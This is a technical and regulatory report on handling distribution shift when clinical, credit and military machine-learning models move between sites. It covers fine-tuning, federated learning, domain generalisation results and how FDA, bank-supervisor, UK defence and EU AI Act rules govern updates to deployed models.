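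A weighted average of the two estimates can be more accurate than either. If d is the difference between the true rates and s is the typical error of the local estimate, the best weight for the local estimate is d² / (d² + s²). The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

| Local patients | Local data only | Outside data only | Best weight for local data | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
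| 25 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 36% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 69% | 3.3 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 90% | 1.9 |

Local data alone did better than outside data alone once there were about 45 local patients. If the rates differed by only 2 points, it would take 400. A real hospital doesn't know the difference between the rates (d) and has to estimate how much weight to give each source, so it gains less from averaging them than the table shows.

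### What outside data are worth

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) measures this trade-off on nine intensive care databases from the United States, Europe and China, covering 400,000 patients. The researchers trained models on outside databases, then measured how many local patients' data a model trained only on local data needed to predict equally well.

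With very few local patients, using the outside model unchanged worked best. With more, it was better to adjust that model to the local data, and with a great many, to train on local data alone. For five of the databases, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For a children's hospital in China, the outside data, which came mostly from adults, were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine (a marker of kidney function).

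To adjust a linear model, Londschien and colleagues choose the coefficients β that minimise

sum over local patients of (y − Xβ)² + α × ‖β − β_outside‖²

A large α keeps the coefficients close to those of the outside model, and a small one lets them fit the local data more closely. The team sets α by repeatedly fitting the model to four-fifths of the local patients and testing it on the rest. For models made of decision trees, they keep the structure of each tree and update only the values at the ends of the branches, which requires fewer patients than growing new trees.

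### Fine-tuning and its risks

*Fine-tuning* applies the same idea to neural networks. It takes a network trained elsewhere and continues training it on the site's own cases. The site can update every parameter, only the last few layers, or just a new output layer. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. A 512 × 512 matrix W contains 262,144 numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together contain only 8,192.

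A model with fewer adjustable parameters is less likely to overfit, which means learning chance patterns in a small sample. Suppose a hospital has four patients with the outcome and records 100 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each patient, each true of half of all patients. About six of those facts will be true of all four patients by chance (100 / 2⁴), and a flexible model could treat them as warning signs.

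Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at what it did well before. A network tuned on surgical patients may lose accuracy in the emergency department because the new training changed weights it used for emergency cases. One remedy, *elastic weight consolidation*, penalises changes to each weight in proportion to how much that weight mattered for the earlier data. Another, *replay*, mixes data from earlier patients into the new training data. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) tests both methods, and a combination of them, on intensive care models that move from clinic to clinic. All three require the earlier clinic to pass on some patient data, which privacy rules may forbid. The loss of earlier accuracy matters mainly to a vendor that updates one model for all its customers, since a hospital that tunes its own copy for its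 own patients can largely ignore it.

The third risk, which is harder to detect, is that the model learns a hospital's diagnostic errors. If doctors often overlook sepsis in older patients, the hospital's records will show too few cases among them, and a model tuned on those records will learn to underestimate their risk. This would look like an improvement in a test on the same hospital's records. The hospital needs to correct a sample of the recorded outcomes before it tunes the model.

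### Adapting with a handful of patients

With only a few known outcomes, a hospital can hardly tell which way of fine-tuning works best. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAdapt*, describe a system that combines several. Each candidate "recipe" specifies a pretrained model, how much of it to update, how to weight the patients and which inputs to use. AutoAdapt fits every recipe to part of the local group, tests it on the rest and gives the recipes weights based on the results. It also considers how closely each pretrained model's original task and data resemble the new ones. The final weights are

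ρ × (learned weights) + (1 − ρ) × (all weight on a default recipe)

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the evidence depends on very few patients. In a test on one outcome with a single positive patient, AutoAdapt always kept the default. From four positive patients onwards, it beat both of the fixed methods in the comparison.

The main tests used networks pretrained on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The table shows the average AUROC over six tasks for each target.

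| Target | Local patients with the outcome | AutoAdapt | Best rival | Fine-tuning all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOTT, a different intensive care unit | 32 | 0.701 | 0.656 | 0.655 |
| MIMIC-IV | 1 to 6 | 0.877 | 0.585 | 0.560 |

The gain on ALOTT is plausible and useful, though an AUROC of 0.70 is modest. Half of the 64 local patients had the outcome, so if the outcome is rare in practice, the hospital would also have to recalibrate the model's predicted probabilities.

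The MIMIC-IV result needs more caution because the data come from the same Boston hospital as the pretraining data, so it doesn't show transfer to a new hospital. The rival methods had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain the gap between them and AutoAdapt. In the death prediction task, only one or two local patients had died, and AutoAdapt requires at least four positive patients before it fits anything new to local data. Its AUROC was still 0.847, against 0.685 for the best rival. Most of that gain probably came from something other than the local outcomes.

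Wang and colleagues used both datasets to develop the system, so its general design may suit those datasets unusually well, even though they kept the test patients' outcomes out of the fitting and the numerical weights. The test groups were also small, with six or seven deaths per run. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.85 from seven deaths has a 95% margin of error of nearly 0.2. An independent team would need to repeat the result elsewhere before a hospital with six positive patients could expect an AUROC near 0.88.

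### Definitions, examples and fine-tuning for text

Users can adapt a language model to a task without retraining it by putting definitions or worked examples in the prompt. In *What Transfers Under Source Shift?* (2026), Li, Ren and colleagues compared these options with fine-tuning for sorting passages about climate risk into four categories, such as governance and strategy. All the labelled examples came from company reports. The team tested the models on other company reports and on a separate collection of shorter, more direct disclosures.

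The table shows the average gain in macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the four categories. Each gain is relative to the same models without that kind of help.

| What the model received | Gain on company reports | Gain on the other source |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen examples | +2.9 points | +2.3 points |
| Examples with wording similar to the passage | +8.0 points | +0.5 points |
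| LoRA fine-tuning | +14.1 points | +3.7 points |

Definitions gave the largest gain of any method on the other source, and they helped more there than on company reports. They explain what the categories mean, whereas similar examples and fine-tuning also convey how company reports are written. The longest definition, with 27 criteria, did worse on average than shorter ones on both sources. Adding a short definition to the fine-tuned models' input raised their scores on the other source by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

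Li and colleagues tested eleven language models on one pair of sources and fine-tuned only four of the models. Some of the lost gain may come from label shift, because strategy made up 62% of the company report passages, while the largest category in the other source made up 31%. When they reversed the roles of the two sources, help from the same source again worked better in all six comparisons. An analyst who expects press releases as well as annual reports should therefore start with definitions and test any fine-tuned model on both.

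### What a shared model is trained to do

A team that trains one model for many sites must decide what the training should minimise. Let R_e be the model's average error at site e.

| Method | What the training minimises |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | The average of R_e over all sites |
| Worst-group training | The largest R_e |
| Invariant-representation methods | The average of R_e + λ × a measure of how much the sites still differ inside the model |
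| Federated learning | Usually the same average as pooled training, without moving the records |

Suppose one model has error rates of 5%, 5% and 20% at three equally large hospitals, and another has 11%, 11% and 12%. Pooled training selects the first because its average error is lower (10% against 11.3%), whereas worst-group training selects the second because its highest error rate is 12% rather than 20%. Pooling the records also gives large sites more weight than small ones unless the team corrects for this.

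Worst-group training protects only against conditions that resemble one of the training groups. In *ColoredMNIST*, an artificial benchmark, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label during training, but one of the tests reverses that link. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that worst-group training was right 21.2% of the time on the reversed test and ordinary pooled training 21.1%. Concentrating on the site with the highest error also brings little benefit if the error is high only because its patients are harder to predict.

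Invariant methods are designed to discard site-specific information. In *adversarial training*, a second network learns to identify the hospital from the main network's internal representation, while the main network learns to prevent this and still predict the outcome. *Invariant risk minimisation* searches for a representation for which the same output layer is best at every hospital. *Anchor regression*, which Londschien and colleagues used, adds a penalty when a model's predictions are too high on average at one site and too low at another.

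The main objection to these methods is that hospitals can differ in ways that matter. In the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, for example, pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in another's. Any representation that reveals pneumonia must therefore reveal something about the hospital, so a method that removes all information about the hospital must also remove some information about pneumonia.

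A *mixed-effects model* gives each hospital its own offset, which keeps lasting differences between hospitals from distorting the estimated effects of age or blood pressure. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) applies this to the length of intensive care stays. A new hospital's offset is unknown, so the model uses the average offset until local outcomes arrive.

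### DomainBed and later tests

*Domain generalisation* aims to make models work well at unseen sites. By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for it, but had tested them under inconsistent conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test built from seven image datasets. A typical task is to train a model on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test whether it recognises the same kinds of object in sketches. Carefully implemented pooled training matched the best published methods.

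*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests one reason. Adding a penalty can make a model fit its training sites less well, and this loss can outweigh the benefit at new sites. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) give similar advice based on theory, recommending ordinary training with limits on the model's complexity, which are set by holding out each site in turn.

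*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares average accuracy on four of the DomainBed collections and shows that little had changed by 2026.

| Training method | Network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | ResNet-50 | 59.8% |
| Adversarial training (DANN) | ResNet-50 | 52.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | ResNet-50 | 52.2% |
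| Matching feature statistics (CORAL) | ResNet-50 | 58.1% |
| Best method for this network (SAGM) | ResNet-50 | 61.9% |
| Ordinary pooled training | DeiT-S, a newer design | 61.9% |

On average, switching to a newer network helped as much as the best special method. But on photographs of wild animals from cameras in new locations, the newer network scored 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for the older one. Of the four tasks, this is probably the closest to a new military theatre, because the animals stay the same while the background changes.

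Some recent papers do report gains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three collections. But its experiments kept the pretrained part of the network fixed, which left ordinary training at 62.2% on a collection where a fully trained ResNet-50 reaches 83.8%. The method may not improve on that stronger baseline.

Earlier studies of intensive care data had also found little benefit from such methods, so Londschien and colleagues' results are an exception. Anchor regression cut the squared error by about 1% to 3% for some of the databases. For several of them, a purely local model would have needed about twice as many patients to gain as much. The strength of the penalty was hard to choose in advance. Leaving out one database at a time gave a sensible value for typical hospitals but too low a value for the most unusual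 ones.

### A hospital study that reports larger gains

In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) combined adversarial training with an invariant-risk penalty. They trained models on three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours.

| Model | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, new hospital | Calibration error, new hospital |
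|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 |
| Ordinary training | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| With both penalties | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 |

The gain at the new hospital was 2.3 points over ordinary training and 3.0 over the pretrained model. AUROC was 0.831 with one of the two penalties alone and 0.834 with the other alone, so both seem to have contributed. The share of patients whose hospital could be identified from the representation fell from 72% to 40%.

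These figures come from one held-out hospital. The paper neither names the four systems nor gives confidence intervals, so readers can't judge how much of the gain is due to chance or to that particular hospital. Holding out each of the four in turn would have been a stronger test. The method also assumes that local practice affects what staff record but not what happens to the patient. That assumption fails for the pneumonia patients with asthma, who survived because staff sent them to intensive care. Given the record of similar methods on DomainBed, a hospital should treat a gain of two to three points as possible and check it against well-tuned pooled training.

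### Federated learning

Hospitals often can't pool their records for legal reasons, and rival banks or allied armed forces may not want to. *Federated learning* lets them train a shared model anyway. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging*, describe the usual steps. A central server sends the same starting model to every site. Each site trains it on its own records and returns only the changed parameters. The server averages them, sends out the result and begins another round. In the standard method, FedAvg, the average is

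θ_new = sum over sites of (n_k / n) × θ_k

where θ_k are the parameters from site k, n_k is its number of cases and n is the total. If hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter, the new value is 0.44. The smallest hospital has little influence, so federated learning can average away its peculiarities just as pooling does.

Some variants allow for differences between sites. FedProx penalises each site's model for moving far from the shared model, which keeps training stable. With FedBN, each site keeps its own normalisation layers, which rescale the data inside the network, and shares the rest. This suits measurement shift, such as when scanners differ in contrast. The parameters a site returns can still reveal something about its records, so it may need further privacy protection.

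*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 122,251 intensive care stays from three American health systems. The network learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, and a simple classifier then uses the network's internal representation to predict 12 outcomes. The table gives the average AUROC after one pass through the training data.

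| | Chicago | Northwestern | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays available for training | 15,400 | 46,000 | 24,100 |
| Local model | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Federated model, ten rounds | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Pooled model | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |

The federated model came within about 0.02 of the pooled one but did not beat the local models. Pooling itself helped only slightly, and after longer training the pooled model beat the local models by an average of 0.006. Five to ten rounds of exchange were enough. The choice of averaging method mattered much more, since the alternative FedAdam scored 0.13 to 0.17 below the pooled model.

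Sharing helped most where local data were scarce. A federated model trained on the other two systems' data generally beat a local model trained on few patients, but local models caught up at roughly 3,000 patients. This agrees fairly well with Londschien and colleagues' estimates. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) similarly found that a pretrained intensive care model helped a new site most when the site had fewer than 5,000 cases.

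### Do larger pretrained models remove the problem?

A model pretrained on data from enough hospitals might already have been trained on most of the differences found at a new one. Burkhart and colleagues' results offer some support for this. When they used a network from one health system at another, its average AUROC fell by 0.025, compared with 0.079 for LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. However, the comparison seems to give the network an advantage. The study fitted the network's final classifier on each dataset's own training patients, so the transferred network would have had local outcomes to learn from, while LightGBM did not.

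Pathology provides a more direct test because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten large pretrained models it examined strongly encoded which centre an image came from. When the models confused two cancer types, it was often because the images came from the same centre. A later analysis of 20 models, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), gave robustness scores between 0.46 and 0.88. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust.

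Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve pretrained pathology models were more robust to altered images than older networks, but that medium-sized models did as well as the largest. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) compared how well models identify similar tissue images across different sources. Pathology models trained on more than 100 million image tiles did no better than those trained on far fewer, and even the cheapest general language models that accept images outperformed all the pathology models. The models in both studies also differ in design and training method, so neither study isolates the effect of size.

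Training models for robustness may help more than making them larger. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average robustness score of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, one model's representation of lymph node images grouped them by medical centre. Afterwards it grouped them by whether they contained tumour, although none of the five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning. Filiot and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such models, also report a 43% improvement in performance, but that figure is based on rankings. On one of the benchmarks, which covers diagnosis and prognosis, the average score rose only from 54.9 to 56.6.

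For patient records, more data from elsewhere helps, but local outcome data usually helps more. Londschien and colleagues cite a scaling study in which quadrupling the outside data gave about the same gain as doubling the local data. In *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026), 13 times more pretraining data cut the average ranking error by about 4%, while ten times more patients with known outcomes cut it by about 8%. Larger networks also need more records. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025), which used one hospital's data, found no further gains beyond 28 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models.

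Pretraining can expose a model to more scanners and more kinds of patient, so it should help with covariate and measurement shift, but it can't teach the model how a particular hospital decides whom to test or treat. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) makes the related point that a model may generalize to new patients but not to new measurement practices. Where local practice changes the relation between inputs and outcomes, the model still needs outcome data from that site, or inputs that describe the practice.

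### Choosing a route

If only the predicted probabilities are wrong, recalibration takes less work than any kind of retraining. Otherwise the choice depends mainly on how many local cases have known outcomes. The amounts in the table are rough and come mostly from intensive care. A bank with a default rate of 1% would need more cases, because so few of its borrowers default. A team near one of the table's boundaries should try both approaches and compare them on recent local cases that neither model has seen.

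| Local cases with known outcomes | Main kind of shift | What sites can share | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Covariate | Records | Pooled training, tested by leaving out one site at a time |
| None | Measurement | A trained model | Convert the inputs and keep the shared model |
| A handful with the outcome | Any | A trained model | Keep the shared model while collecting outcomes |
| Dozens to a few thousand | Moderate concept shift | A trained model | Fine-tune a small part of the shared model |
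| A few thousand at each of several sites | Covariate or measurement | Parameters, but no records | Federated learning, then local adjustment |
| Many thousands | Strong concept shift | Nothing | Local model |

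## Changing a deployed model under regulatory control

A regulator approves a specific version of a model, because its evidence comes from tests of that version. When a site's data shift, the approved version may start to fail, but an updated one has not passed the same tests. Banning all changes lets the model's errors grow, but if anyone may change it, the approval means little because the regulator has not examined the version in use.

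### Banks

US bank supervisors leave most decisions about changing a deployed model to the bank. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that American banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), recommends that a bank check whether each model still performs as expected when its products, clients or markets change. If results stay outside limits the bank has set, it should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. SR 26-2 also drops SR 11-7's call for a review of every model at least once a year, and the frequency now depends on the model's importance and how often new data arrive.

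The approval therefore comes from inside the bank. SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", review by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to object, and have enough standing to force a change. A bank normally validates a model before first use, but in an urgent case it may use the model before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. A lender could use this option to recalibrate a model quickly in a recession.

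The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. The bank should validate the product, compare its predictions with outcomes, and document and justify any customisation. It can do much of this without the code, by running the model on past loans. It also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce each new version. Otherwise, the bank may mistake a model update for a change in its borrowers.

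SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that extracts figures from company accounts, but it does cover the credit model that uses those figures.

The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. A bank's claim to follow SR 26-2 is therefore weak evidence of good practice. The bank's own limits, review dates and records of past changes would be better evidence. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI.

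The European Union is much stricter about models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use such a model, and a 2014 regulation sorts later changes by their effect on risk-weighted lending, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. A change needs new permission if it cuts this total by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for the whole group. A smaller cut of at least 5% for the covered loans requires two months' notice. Some changes, such as a new definition of default, need permission whatever their effect on the total. The European Banking Authority has since consulted on revising these rules.

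Suppose a recalibration lowers a portfolio's risk-weighted total from €10 billion to €8.4 billion. Because this is a 16% cut, the bank has to keep the old model until its supervisor agrees to the change. The delay can be harmful, but an outside check is valuable because correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make a portfolio look safer than it is, as in Tasche's example. The numerical limits apply only to cuts, since the supervisor's main worry is that the bank will hold too little capital. They don't apply to a scorecard that only decides who gets a credit card.

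### The FDA's change control plan

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the US regulator, the FDA, before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. An optional *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise specified future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write one for AI devices. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

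A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists each change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. For local changes, it also gives the local conditions that justify them. The *modification protocol* covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

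If the description includes a later change, and the work on it followed the protocol and met its pass marks, the manufacturer releases and documents the update without returning to the FDA. Otherwise, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission.

The following plan is invented. It covers a sepsis model at one hospital, where the current alert threshold is a score of 30.

| | New threshold | Retraining |
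|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sensitivity below 55% over six months | No threshold in the permitted range passes |
| Permitted change | Any score from 20 to 40 | The network's last layer, with the same inputs |
| Test data | 200 septic patients, and all others from the same months, whom the team did not use to choose the threshold | The latest six months of local records, kept out of the training, and the original test data |
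| Pass marks | Sensitivity of at least 60%, with at least 15% of alerts correct | The same locally, and no age group loses more than five points of sensitivity in either dataset |
| Update | Notify staff, revise the labelling and check weekly for three months | The same, after a one-month silent trial |

Suppose sensitivity falls to 52% and the manufacturer proposes a threshold of 24. In the test, the model raises 700 alerts and catches 126 of the 200 septic patients. Sensitivity is 63%, and 18% of alerts are correct, so the change passes, but the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 56% to 70%. If a stricter plan required the whole interval to lie above 60%, the model would have to catch about 67% of the 200 septic patients.

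A year later, none of the permitted thresholds passes, so the manufacturer retrains the last layer. Sensitivity rises to 65% overall but falls from 62% to 50% among patients over 80, so the update fails. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted test file. Relaxing the pass mark for older patients or adding doctors' notes as an input would change the plan itself, which generally requires a new submission. If the over-80 group contained only 50 septic patients, the fall would amount to six more missed cases, so the plan should also set a minimum size for each group.

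The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If manufacturers compared each version only with the latest one, five updates that each lost two points of sensitivity could all pass, even though the device had lost ten in total.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, gives the example of an imaging device whose plan allows updates that detect possible cancers faster, as long as accuracy does not fall below a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no submission. A submission is required to use the device with a different dose of its imaging drug, because the plan does not include that change.

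The plan covers the manufacturer's changes, so a hospital that wants to retrain the model cannot rely on it. The FDA recommends that the device's labelling disclose the plan and, after an update, describe the change and current performance. A hospital should treat updated labelling as a reason to repeat its local validation, at least briefly.

### Which drift is significant?

The FDA's guidance leaves manufacturers to propose the triggers their plans need. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of a working group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator. The group judges drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Abrupt drift takes days or weeks, while gradual drift may take five to ten years. Impact includes harm to patients, legal duties, unfair effects on particular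 groups, and extra work for staff.

Their review describes a breast screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the X-ray equipment, although the AI model had not changed. If the rate had risen from 3% to 9%, the system would have recalled 600 more women in every 10,000 screened. Expressing drift as the number of people affected is more useful than setting a single limit on AUROC or the population stability index, because a small fall in performance matters more in some uses than in others.

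Rotalinti and colleagues propose a warning threshold, which prompts investigation, and a more serious action threshold, which prompts intervention. They give no numbers, since acceptable risk depends on the use. If a hospital set the thresholds at sensitivities of 57% and 52%, a model that started at 60% and lost one point a year would reach the warning threshold after three years and the action threshold after eight. A sudden loss of ten points would cross both at once, but a hospital that checked only every three months could miss it for up to three months.

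These thresholds are hard to apply to small samples. With 100 septic patients a quarter, one quarter's result cannot reliably distinguish 57% from 52%, so the hospital would have to pool results from several quarters before acting on a gradual decline.

The review also classifies a manufacturer's change to an alert threshold as concept drift. The term is misleading because the change doesn't alter P(Y|X). But the change can affect patients as much as a new model would, so it should be subject to the same control.

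### The FDA's position in late 2026

The FDA has asked how to handle drift but has not yet set rules for it. On 30 September 2025 it issued a request for comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how to define and respond to a decline in performance. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and the FDA stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance.

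Industry mostly opposed new rules. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* that two manufacturers' associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, and the device company Olympus wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality systems. These systems already require manufacturers to handle complaints and monitor feedback. The American Hospital Association asked for better reporting of adverse events, because the current form has categories such as malfunction, injury and death but does not cover details of risks specific to AI.

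Existing quality systems can accommodate drift monitoring, but complaints alone will not reveal gradual drift. If a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, it misses 50 of every 100 septic patients instead of 40. No single missed patient shows that performance has fallen, so nobody has a malfunction to report. Detecting the fall requires a count of outcomes, which better categories on the reporting form would not provide.

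By October 2026 the FDA had made it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It also plans draft guidance on generative AI. Its August discussion paper on the subject drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). In December, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reported a contract to build a system for tracking AI devices after release. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 of these devices and has had no central way to follow their performance.

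### Armed forces

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) makes the organisation that uses a model responsible for monitoring and retesting it. The organisation must monitor both the operating environment and the model's performance, at a rate that suits the context. Monitoring the environment matters because a drone can leave its operating envelope before anyone has enough outcomes to measure a fall in accuracy. The policy doesn't specify a rate, so a team could meet its wording by checking every day or every 90 days.

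After retraining, the team must test the model's old abilities as well as its new ones. If the model was retrained on snow, for example, the team must show that it still works in desert. The team must also show that the model performs satisfactorily after a substantial change to the host system, such as a new processor, even if the model is the same. When a model passes from a development team to an operational unit, the senior officer responsible for AI in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk.

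JSP 936 recommends that contracts cover access to data and algorithms as well as the finished model. Without that access, a force may need the supplier's help to retrain a model for a new theatre.

The policy allows for incomplete compliance. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point", and teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from its component organisations after the first year. All of them reported a shortage of qualified staff as their most significant problem. The ministry was still turning the policy into guidance for particular uses, suppliers varied in ability, and organisations wanted more consistent contract terms. The organisations assessed themselves, and the summary gives no count of the models they monitored, retested or withdrew.

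The closest American counterpart to JSP 936 is the Pentagon's directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version requires new tests when a system changes, including through machine learning, to check that the system still works as designed and keeps its safety features. The directive is narrower than JSP 936, which also covers logistics planning and personnel software.

### The EU AI Act

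The EU's AI Act will place further controls on hospitals and banks. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. Rotalinti and colleagues give an earlier timetable because they wrote before the amendment.

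Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment, which is similar to the FDA's plan. A hospital or bank that substantially modifies a purchased model takes on the provider's legal duties for the whole product, so it needs to find out before retraining the model whether that would count as a substantial modification.

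The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion does not cover civilian use of the same equipment, such as when a mountain rescue service adopts an army's search drone.

### Releasing a new version

The same sequence works in all three sectors, though the evidence at each step differs. It starts with a trigger the team wrote down in advance, such as a limit on sensitivity, a new accounting standard or a move to new terrain. The team then confirms the cause before changing the model, because recalibration does not repair a broken data feed.

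The team then tests the candidate on new data to see whether the update solves the problem, and on old data to see whether the model has lost earlier abilities. A loss on old data is acceptable only if the conditions behind those data will not return, as when the bank has closed a product. A model retrained in winter, for instance, must still work in summer. If the team compares several candidates, it should retest the best one on cases not yet used for training or testing.

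Someone who did not build the update should approve it against the pass marks set before the test and check whether a regulator must also agree. Release then begins on a small scale.

| | First stage | What it can reveal quickly | What rollback cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | One emergency department for two weeks | Broken inputs or a jump in alerts | Treatment that came too late |
| Bank | 5% of applications, chosen at random | An unexpected approval rate | Loans the bank has already made |
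| Armed force | One unit on exercise | Missed objects in familiar terrain | What an opponent has learned in later use |

A first stage reveals large failures but not small ones. If the emergency department sees four septic patients a day and the team expects a sensitivity of 63%, the model should catch about 35 of 56 cases in two weeks. If its true sensitivity is 40%, it will catch about 22, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A fall of five points would mean only about three fewer cases caught, which is within ordinary variation. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the full release.

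*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. The team has to keep that version ready to run, with its threshold and unit conversions, and name someone who can order the switch at any hour. It should also rehearse the switch. If the shift was also causing the old version to fail, going back to it is unsafe, and the team needs a fallback that does not use the model, such as routine screening by nurses or manual review of loan applications.

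The record of a model change should include what changed, why, on which data, with what results, who approved it, and when each site received it. FDA rules require manufacturers to keep such records for the device's expected life, and for no less than two years after release. Every prediction should also include the model's version number. A default may come a year after the loan decision, and without that number the bank can't tell which version made the mistake.

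### Are site-by-site versions workable?

The FDA's guidance allows local versions, so the main obstacle is practical. Suppose a vendor supplies 200 hospitals and updates each local version twice a year. A separate submission for each of the 400 updates would overwhelm both the vendor and the regulator. With a change control plan, the FDA reviews one procedure, but the vendor must still test all 400 updates properly. If 40 of them are unacceptable and each test has an 80% chance of catching an unacceptable update, about eight will reach hospitals each year.

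Small hospitals have too few cases to test updates often. A hospital with 20 encounters a day and a sepsis rate of 2% needs 250 days to collect 100 septic patients, so it could not properly test two updates a year. Having many versions of a model in use also makes rare faults harder to find. If the same fault harms one patient at each of five hospitals that run different versions, the vendor may treat the reports as unrelated.

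A shared model with a few local settings avoids much of this. Each hospital has its own threshold, and perhaps its own recalibration intercept and slope, all within ranges the regulator has approved. With all three settings at each of 200 hospitals, the vendor has 600 numbers to track but only one network to investigate if something goes wrong. Local settings cannot correct the order in which the model ranks patients if a shift has made that order wrong, so fully retrained versions would still make sense for the few large hospitals with enough outcome data to test them.

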